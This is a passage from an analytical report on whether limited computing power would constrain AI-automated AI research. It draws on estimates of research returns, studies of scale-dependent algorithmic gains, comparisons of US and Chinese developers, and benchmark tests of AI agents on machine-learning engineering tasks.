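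For most other software, the only data available is an average rate of progress over several years. Epoch AI also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning, logic solvers and linear programming (a standard method for planning and scheduling problems). The median was above 1 in all four, but each estimate combined a single data point about progress with the number of people publishing in the field. Tadepalli has since collected the main estimates.

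| Field | Estimate by | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Epoch AI | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| AI on fixed tasks | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

An r of 1.89 means that doubling cumulative research effort makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient, while an r of 0.83 means 1.8 times. Both values are far above the roughly 0.3 that economists estimate for the American economy as a whole, but only the language-model range lies entirely above 1.

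Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who produced that range, do not trust it much. In November 2025 they listed flaws in both parts of the ratio. They had measured research effort by counting papers on language processing, but language models also use ideas from other fields. Residual connections, for example, which let information skip layers of a network, owe much to work in computer vision. Including all vision papers would not fix this, since most have nothing to do with language.

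The calculation assumes a constant rate of progress because only an average rate was available, so it can't show whether reasoning models made progress faster.

Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute spending about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, to match its estimated share of research spending, so total effort grew 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, which gives an r of about 0.95. Changing the measure of effort moves the language-model estimate from well above the threshold to just below it. This measure has the opposite flaw to the count of papers, because it leaves out academic research that OpenAI used. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r again.

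The rate of progress matters just as much. Ho's review argues that replacing the old threefold rate with tenfold should raise estimates of r "several-fold". But because r is a ratio of growth rates, the change would only about double it, from 0.95 to 2.0 in the OpenAI calculation, which is still enough to cross the threshold. Tadepalli found that knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, more than knowing all his other inputs together.

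An r above 1 is not enough if research also needs experiments and the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is 1 and compute has two-thirds of the weight, only the remaining third of research effort can grow, so r falls to a third of its value. The language-model estimate drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and the OpenAI figure drops to 0.67 even with tenfold progress. This reduction does not apply if better algorithms cut the compute needed for experiments as fast as they cut the compute needed to run AI researchers. Davidson made this argument in reply to the compute bottleneck, but no estimate of r shows whether it is correct.

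Historical trends also can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute or on researchers, because both grew throughout the period. Whitfill and colleagues assumed for simplicity that it depends on experimental compute alone, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. Their model fits the steady growth of time horizons since 2019, but a model in which only researchers matter could fit it too.

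### Can researchers replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu looked for evidence in what AI companies bought as prices changed. If researchers and compute are good substitutes, a company will shift its budget sharply towards whichever becomes cheaper. If it needs them in fixed proportions, it will keep buying the same mix. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible, this gives

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

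where K is experimental compute, H is the number of staff, w is their pay and p is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to pay. With a σ of 0, compute per employee stays the same. With a σ of 1 it doubles, and with a σ of 2.58 it rises sixfold.

They applied this to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations, one per company per year. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, the growth models no longer have a cap on research speed, and enough AI researchers could make up for a fixed stock of chips.

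That estimate uses raw compute. Whitfill and Wu's other version uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, measured as its experimental compute divided by the compute of its main training runs. This version gives a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ can't be negative in the model, so the natural reading is zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

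The same purchases support opposite conclusions depending on whether compute is priced per arithmetic operation or per experiment. Each operation became cheaper, but the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive, even relative to staff pay. Meanwhile, the share of spending that went to staff fell. Priced per operation, compute took more of the spending as it got cheaper, which implies that companies treated it as a good substitute for staff. Priced per experiment, it took more of the spending even as it got more expensive, so companies probably could not do without it.

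Neither version is clearly right. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the version that counts raw compute. But accounting for the size of training runs lowered the estimate from 2.58 to about zero, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

The data on experimental compute are the weakest. A news report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and every year. A ratio that changed over time could distort both results, though a wrong but constant ratio would only change the constant in the equation. The ratio itself is also uncertain. In a later paper with Snodin and Becker, Whitfill assumed that training takes only a tenth of the combined compute, which means experiments use nine times as much as training instead of a third as much.

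The fixed ratio is the biggest problem for the version with large experiments, because it implies that every company could run the same number of them every year. If σ were zero, meaning that staff and experiments are needed in fixed proportions, the number of staff should not have grown either. It grew quickly, so the assumption and a σ of zero can't both be right. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate of σ in this version "could be badly wrong".

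Other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites. Both estimates also treat all researchers as alike, so they leave out any gain from AI researchers who choose experiments better than people do.

### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover. This would avoid the main problem with the historical data, which is that the companies with more chips also had more staff, more money and often better methods.

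The teams' compute budgets would have to differ enormously for a comparison to distinguish between values of σ. In the production function from the growth models, with equal weights, a team with half the usual compute would work at 73 percent of its normal speed if σ is 2.58 and at 50 percent if σ is zero. Ordinary differences in talent could easily hide the gap between those two speeds. With a hundredth of the compute, the speeds would be 35 percent and 1 percent.

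To test which of Whitfill and Wu's versions is right, the experimenters could keep the budgets the same and vary the size of the model that the discoveries have to improve. Randomizing budgets alone would not settle this. If raw compute is what matters, teams working towards a model ten times as large should progress just as fast. If experiments have to be near full size, those teams could run only a tenth as many and would slow down accordingly.

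Ho and Whitfill also want to test directly whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. Outsiders can run such tests up to a moderate size, but testing the largest models requires a training run of that size, which few organisations besides the leading AI companies can afford.

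## Training experiments: which algorithmic gains need larger scale

Training experiments can separate the effects of compute and algorithms, which historical records can't fully do. Researchers measure how much compute a model needs to reach a given error with and without an algorithmic change. The difference shows the change's effect, but only at the sizes they test.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach's team at MIT used this method to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They started with a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 3.6 million weights, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. The table shows how many times more compute the model needed with each older component.

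| Modern component | Older component | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each processing step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a rule for updating weights | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 times |
| Cosine schedule for step sizes | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 times |

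Together, the changes saved less compute than these figures suggest. Reverting four components at once should have required 3.55 times the compute, but it required only 1.33 times. The team compares swapping a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than a Model T did. Estimates that multiply the gains from separate tests therefore overstate progress.

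The team also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the standard design before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries a summary forward, while a Transformer compares all the words with each other at once. The small modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Adding published estimates for changes the team did not test, including better data, brings the total gain to about 76-fold. The historical estimate is 290 times as large.

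### The Transformer's growing lead

To explain the gap, the team trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. These formulas fit the results:

Transformer: error = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

LSTM: error = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the error that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The Transformer's larger exponent means that its error falls faster as compute grows. If an LSTM's compute increases tenfold, a Transformer's needs to increase only about fivefold to match the improvement. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach an error of 5.3, but 29 times to reach 4.4. A scale-dependent gain is an improvement that, like this one, saves a larger share of compute in larger training runs.

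The team extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer cuts the compute needed 352-fold. Rebalancing model size and data cuts it another 3.7-fold, and everything else they counted cuts it a further 2.6-fold. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88 percent of it, measured in doublings.

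The rebalancing corrected a rule that OpenAI researchers had published in 2020. Under the old rule, 100 times the compute meant a model 29 times larger, trained on only 3.5 times as much data. The newer rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, increases both about tenfold. The MIT team calculated the compute saving from published formulas without training any models. Their equation gives a saving of 1.2-fold at 10^20 operations and about 18-fold at 10^24. It assumes that developers had followed the old rule, but it is unclear whether they had for many models.

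The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. All the final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, and the LSTM runs used less than a ten-thousandth of the 2023 computing budget. The total gain would be 485-fold if the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were 25 percent larger. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Anson Ho, reviewing an earlier version for Epoch AI, thought the result supported scale-dependence but did not settle the question.

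### Progress without new algorithms

A scale-dependent gain can look like a steady stream of discoveries. If a developer trains the same Transformer design with more compute each year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM keeps rising, even though nobody has invented anything new. The MIT team illustrates this with mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only some of their weights for each word. With compute following its historical trend, their efficiency rises by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs. It doesn't rise relative to ordinary Transformers, because the team assumes a constant twofold advantage over them.

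Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version of the MIT study to estimate how much scale dependence matters. As compute grew, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If each training run had been held at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. This correction would cut the return to research, r, almost in half, moving several estimates from above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration to below it.

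The true effect could be larger still. Forethought cites two studies in which the mixture-of-experts advantage also grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20, so the two figures conflict.

But a slow rate at 10^18 operations does not imply a slow rate at today's scale. A developer whose chips can already support huge runs would benefit immediately from a new scale-dependent method, without needing more chips. At 2023 compute budgets, for example, another discovery as good as the Transformer would cut the compute needed several hundredfold. Nobody knows how many such methods remain, but Forethought argues that each increase in compute may make new ones available, which could make a software intelligence explosion more likely if it starts at a larger scale.

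### When algorithms outrun compute

The table compares the usual formula for capability, A × T, with the extreme model from Cunningham and colleagues, min(A, T) × T. Until year 2, training compute (T) grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency (A) grows threefold. Then the developer stops adding chips, and AI researchers start improving efficiency tenfold a year.

| Year | T | A | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
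|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 400 | 150 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 450 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 4,500 | 7.2 million | 2.56 million |
| 4 | 1,600 | 45,000 | 72 million | 2.56 million |

Up to year 2 the formulas give identical results, so no one could tell them apart using historical data. After that, capability in the extreme model can rise only 3.6-fold, the ratio of T to A when the chips stopped growing. The feedback loop then breaks, however high r is. But extra compute becomes more valuable. In year 4, doubling T would double capability under the usual formula but quadruple it under the extreme one.

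Cunningham and colleagues replied that researchers may have found such algorithms only because their compute was growing. Without that growth, researchers would have had little reason to look for them and no way to test them. Academic laboratories already look for ways to make better use of small runs, at least to some extent.

A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible gives some idea of how well deliberate search at small scale works. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that progress with model size and data fixed was about 1.6-fold a year. Such a search therefore finds improvements, but more slowly than the threefold yearly gain in the historical estimates. The contest leaves out gains from better data, and AI researchers could put far more work into the search than the contestants did.

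### Discovering a method and using it

Researchers do not always need a large run to discover a method that works best in large runs. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips, roughly 1/300 of the 2023 budget above. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), the source of that figure, catalogues 36 innovations behind the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than GPT-2's training used, or on eight H100 chips.

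Nine of the 36 algorithmic gains needed almost no operations, because they carry out the same calculations more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of the nine still need many chips for a brief test. For the rest of the 36, the compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in training runs grew roughly fourfold. Experiments have therefore shrunk relative to the largest models, which counts against the version of Whitfill and Wu's model in which experiments must stay near full size.

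Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each method. Failed attempts and later large-scale tests could have used much more compute. The catalogue also omits post-training and anything companies kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with less compute might have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner.

Small experiments can also lead researchers to reject a method that would help larger models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates innovations that need a lot of compute to show their main benefits from those that help at every scale. It then tests several of them on models with about 50 million and 110 million weights. In the table, a value above 1 means the method saved compute, and a value below 1 means it wasted compute.

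| Method | Expected to need scale? | 50 million weights | 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | No | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | No | 1.87 | 1.35 |

By the paper's scores, sparse attention, which relates each word to only some of the earlier ones, nearly doubled the compute the smaller model needed but raised the larger one's only slightly. It may even have saved compute in the larger model, which finished with a lower error than the baseline and so, by the paper's definition, should score above 1. The two methods that supposedly help at every scale helped less in the larger model. Combined with FlashAttention, a faster way to compute standard attention, they reduced compute 3.5-fold in the smaller model and 1.8-fold in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues tested only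 two model sizes in short training runs, so they can't show whether those gains would level off or disappear at larger scales.

### Do small runs predict large ones?

Muon, a newer rule for updating a model's weights, can keep its advantage over the older AdamW at larger scales, but the size of that advantage is uncertain. *Muon* (2025) reports that the method needed about half of AdamW's compute at every scale tested. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) finds a speedup of only about 10 percent at 1.2 billion weights, or 20 to 30 percent with an improved variant, which still beat AdamW at 8 billion weights.

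A new method's gains can look larger than they are when the older method is poorly tuned. In *Tune the Baseline First* (2026), properly tuning standard Muon removed about nine-tenths of the benefit of a proposed change to it. The remaining benefit grew with model size, but this trend rests on only three sizes, the largest with 94 million weights.

Muon also does well in larger tests. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), a model with 72 billion weights reached a lower error with Muon than with AdamW while processing twice as much data per step. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon's advantage was stable from 1.3 to 15 billion weights, but its steps took longer, so AdamW reached intermediate levels of error in less time. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 have all adopted Muon, so its benefits evidently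 extend to very large models.

Choices about training data carry over less reliably from small models to large ones. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), showing a model the same data 36 times worked better than 24 times at 35 million weights, but worse at 80 million. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) finds that small runs do best with only the top 3 percent of documents. According to its fitted trend, the best share at 10^23 operations is the top 10 or 30 percent, depending on the document collection. This change in the best share is predictable, so researchers could plan for it without a full-sized run.

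Better experimental methods can also make small runs more informative. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) draws on more than 20,000 training runs. With standard step sizes, the correlation between small and large models' rankings of data recipes was below 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. With much smaller steps, it rose above 0.92. AI researchers could use such methods to learn more from a fixed number of chips.

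Post-training is harder to study this way. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares eight algorithms in about 240 runs on models with up to 7 billion weights, and the best algorithm changed with both model size and task. Forethought expects reinforcement learning on checkable problems to depend on scale too, because a model can learn from right answers only if it sometimes finds them. But nobody has published a measurement of how much compute this kind of reinforcement learning saves at different scales.

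Developers can reduce the risk by testing each change at several model sizes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "ladder" of increasingly large models. At each size, Beam's developers calculate how much compute the old recipe would need to match the new one's error, and they accept a change only if it reliably saves compute across the ladder. They also limit the smaller models' data to match the shortage the final model will face. Testing on the ladder catches gains that fade as models grow, but it could also reject a method like sparse attention that makes the smallest models worse. To find such methods, AI researchers would have to use scarce compute on larger trials of ideas that had failed in small ones.

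## Comparisons between developers with more and less computing power

AI companies spend far more on experiments and other exploratory work than on the training runs that produce their models. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024, based on figures the company had shown to investors. Research and training cost about $5 billion, and running models for users cost about $1.8 billion. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs for that period's models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost only about $500 million. The rest of the $5 billion went on trial runs, synthetic data, models OpenAI never released and other research.

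Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong.

| Company | Period | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
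| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's share would be about 12 percent without its video models. The shares also measure spending rather than arithmetic operations, and the two differ because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

OpenAI could have made its final runs several times larger by cancelling experiments, but it evidently thought the experiments were worth more because they showed what to train. Cancelling every final run would have freed only about 11 percent more money for experiments, so a laboratory that wants many more experiments has to get more chips or take them from its users. This doesn't show that experiments are irreplaceable, since a company may spend heavily on them because they are cheaper than the extra researchers who could do without them. Evidence of what happens when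 compute becomes scarce is needed to tell whether researchers can replace experiments.

### Chinese developers under export controls

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. This created a natural experiment, because it limited Chinese developers' compute for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. The experiment is imperfect because Chinese startups also have far less capital than their American rivals, as Kyle Chan noted in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

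Chips are also smuggled into China despite the controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 Nvidia H100 equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's compute, so the country had roughly 2 million H100 equivalents in total. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Chinese developers can also rent chips, as MiniMax does for all its research, so counts of the chips a company owns understate the compute it can use.

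Chan says the shortage pushed Chinese companies towards algorithmic solutions. They relied heavily on mixture-of-experts models, and DeepSeek developed its own form of sparse attention. This is some evidence for Cunningham and colleagues' argument that researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that suit it.

Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the best models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind on its release in November 2026 and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag grew only because no better open model had come out in between. American companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept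 private, which would make the real gap longer.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index by an average of seven months, and never by less than four. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks, including two whose questions developers could not have trained on.

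Some of the disagreement may arise because developers have optimised models for popular benchmarks. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind by Raschka's measure. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a much larger gap in cyberattack ability. In tests on 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the best models did so on 20 of them on average. But this is only one field, and Moonshot may have put less work into it.

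Access to chips does not guarantee a leading model either. Amazon rents computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic, but its own model, Ergo, was 177 days behind in December 2026, almost twice as far behind as Kimi. Ergo was the best American model with downloadable weights. Anthropic had about a third less computing power than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but its Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's ranking a year later.

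A short gap is more impressive when algorithms improve slowly. Suppose a developer has the leader's algorithms but only a tenth of its training compute. If the leader's training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold, and the smaller developer should be about 11 months behind. If efficiency instead grows tenfold, it should be about 7.5 months behind, which is close to the average gap that Epoch AI found. To be only three months behind, the smaller developer would need algorithms four or five times as efficient as the leader's, or outside help.

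### Learning from the leader

Chinese developers did have outside help, including distillation from American models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot had. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts do not consider this the only explanation for their progress. Anthropic has an interest in the matter. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that it blamed distillation for the narrowing gap while urging tighter export controls.

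Published methods also helped. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that Chinese laboratories can work close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute because most of them publish their code and weights. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes that model as the result of scaling up methods the field already knew. But the leaders can also use published Chinese methods, so the gap between models may not reflect everything that researchers with little compute discovered.

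A company that learns from others can skip experiments and put more of its compute into final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in their spending figures. MiniMax devoted a higher share to final runs, which fits the idea, but Z.ai's share was about the same as OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, add several other kinds of American help, including training environments that Chinese companies bought, knowledge gained through espionage or returning staff, and the use of American models in research. With so much help available, the Chinese record shows that a developer can follow closely with much less compute. It says little about whether the leader could advance without more compute, since an AI that was improving itself beyond every other system would have nobody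 to copy.

### Training compute across 809 models

A comparison of many developers depends less on any one company's circumstances. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation to the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

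ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Ten times the training compute adds 0.79 to the left side of the equation, enough to raise a score of 50 percent to 69 percent. The period effect covers methods that the whole field adopted. The developer effect is the "secret sauce", a company's lasting advantage over small developers with the same compute. The model effect covers whatever the other terms don't explain.

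Across all the models, compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores, and the model effect explained nearly half. The breakdown was different for the best models. The table divides up the gain from Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, which scored 30 percent, to GPT-4.5, the best of the last period, which scored 85 percent.

| Source of the gain | Contribution |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
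| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

More compute accounts for more than the entire gain. Another factor's contribution is negative because GPT-4.5 used its compute poorly by OpenAI's standards. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, and that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute grows more slowly.

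That percentage is probably too high. It relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10^27 operations, 5,000 times as many as Llama 2. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI instead assumed a run on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips lasting 90 to 165 days. At the middle of those ranges, with the chips running at 30 percent of full speed, the run would use about 2 × 10^26 operations, a twentieth of the outside estimate. Extra compute would then account for about 1.9 of the 2.5 points.

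The result also depends on the slope. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute added only 0.47 points, rather than 0.79. With that slope and the original estimate for GPT-4.5, compute would account for about 1.7 points. Compute is still the largest contributor in both cases, as it was when Mertens and colleagues left out the models with the most uncertain compute figures. But better algorithms and data probably contributed more than the headline implies.

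The evidence that some developers have proprietary methods that save compute is strongest for small models. To reach the same score, Microsoft's models needed about a sixtieth of the compute that small developers' models needed, and DeepSeek's needed a little under half. However, Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on synthetic text from other models, which probably exaggerates its advantage, as distillation does. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are too imprecise to show any advantage over small developers.

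The estimated shared progress is equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, but all of it falls between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third. Progress across the field is unlikely to have stopped in 2024, so the equation probably can't cleanly separate general progress from the other effects.

The variation within companies may be the most interesting result for self-improvement. After allowing for release date, a developer's more efficient models (at the 90th percentile) needed 1/41 of the compute that its less efficient ones (at the 10th) needed to get the same score. Specialised training and errors in the compute figures explain part of this gap. If much of the rest comes from choices that researchers could learn to make better, AI researchers could make large gains on the same chips.

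The study also left out reasoning models. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI describes this as an exception to OpenAI's habit of using about 100 times more in each generation. So a company can improve its best model without a larger training run. But OpenAI's total compute still grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, and roughly half of what it used that year went to research and training.

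### If compute growth slowed

Whitfill and colleagues used past trends to forecast what a slowdown in compute would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, compute lengthens the horizon directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through experiments that lead to better algorithms:

growth of time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of research and training compute

Here e is again the elasticity of the horizon to training compute, and r is the return to research. If both stay constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. If the model also includes human researchers, and their number keeps growing at its usual rate, the horizon's growth falls by about 45 percent instead of 50.

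For example, a horizon that starts at four hours and doubles every seven months reaches a month of work, about 167 hours, in a little over three years. If it doubles every 14 months, it takes more than six years. A slowdown therefore delays distant milestones more than near ones.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI that completes month-long software tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. If each further increase in compute helped less than the last, the delays would be longer, and even an AI that can complete week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

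Recent progress does not fit the formula well. Tadepalli put the horizon's recent doubling time at about 131 days, much shorter than the seven months in the forecast. If the horizon's growth were strictly proportional to that of compute, compute growth would have had to rise from about fourfold to more than ninefold a year, but OpenAI's compute grew nearly fourfold in 2024 and about 4.5-fold in 2025. Better use of compute in post-training could explain the difference, as could AI assistance with research, which the model leaves out.

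### Past gains and automated research

Mertens and colleagues measured how much training compute contributed to past gains while people did the research. Whether compute would limit automated research is a separate question, and the answer depends on experimental compute and on how well AI labour can replace it.

Suppose a developer's training compute has been growing fourfold a year and its algorithmic efficiency threefold. Compute then accounts for 56 percent of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings. If the developer stops adding chips but gets a thousand times as much research labour, the production function with equal weights implies that research becomes about 5 times as fast with an elasticity of substitution of 0.71, and 32 times as fast with an elasticity of 1. Compute's share of past growth is 56 percent in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which elasticity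 is right.

Even if better algorithms had produced nearly all past gains, a shortage of chips could still limit automated research, because people found those algorithms with the help of experiments that used most of the laboratories' research compute. If gains from algorithms depend on scale, then the cause of past gains does bear on whether chips limit automated research, since some new algorithms would improve results only in larger training runs.

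Differences in experimental budgets are more relevant to automated research than differences in training runs. OpenAI's spending on research and training compute in 2024 was 23 times Z.ai's and 35 times MiniMax's over roughly the same period. If each company had relied only on its own experiments, and researchers' work could not substitute for experiments, companies with so little compute should have fallen steadily further behind. Chinese developers as a group did not, but they could also learn from the leaders' experiments.

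A slowdown by the leaders would help distinguish between these explanations. tilmanr and Schaeffer want to know what would then happen to the gap, because the answer affects whether American companies can safely slow down. If Chinese developers kept improving at their usual pace with no stronger models to learn from, that would be good evidence that a laboratory can make rapid progress with relatively few chips. If their progress slowed too, much of everyone's progress had probably depended on the leaders' larger experiments.

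## Tests of AI agents on AI research tasks

Tests measure more directly how much AI research agents could do without people, which comparisons between companies can't show. The testers give an agent a research problem, some chips for experiments and a fixed budget of time or money. A program then scores the result, for example by timing the agent's improved training code. Skilled people attempt the same problem under similar conditions, and their scores serve as the human baseline.

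Whether AI agents or human experts score higher can depend on how much time they have. RE-Bench, a test METR published in 2024, has seven problems in machine-learning engineering, such as writing faster code for a graphics chip or using small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at these problems. With two hours in total, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agents. The agents tried out ideas more than ten times as fast as the experts did, but extra time helped the agents less.

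On at least some problems of this kind, AI agents have since overtaken people at eight hours too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each of the company's new models tries to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours for a fourfold speedup. The test doesn't show whether AI would still lead if both had much longer, since a researcher with a month might get much further.

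### Agents and people on equal budgets

In July, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the researchers on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The agent's costs include running the model and running its experiments.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, the small-model training contest that Gundlach analysed. Contestants train a model to a fixed level of error on eight H100 chips, and they cut the time this takes from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026. METR estimated the cost of this work by interviewing two of the most prolific contestants and having a language model guess the hours spent on each record. This came to about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent cut in training time, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

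Six models then worked alone for up to five days each, with 32 H100 chips and up to $10,000, starting from the 78th record. Training times vary by chance, so METR did at least 40 reruns of every solution that seemed faster. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which gives them an expenditure horizon of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best and cut training time by about 1.5 percent, while GPT-5.5 cut it by about 1 percent. Anthropic's test probably produced far larger gains because its starting code left more to improve, whereas the contestants had already made the NanoGPT code more than 30 times as fast.

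The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed cost of each 1 percent gain by people changes the estimate of Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. The small size of the gains is more certain. At $2,500 for each 1 percent, people could have matched Opus 4.8's result for about $3,750, whereas METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000.

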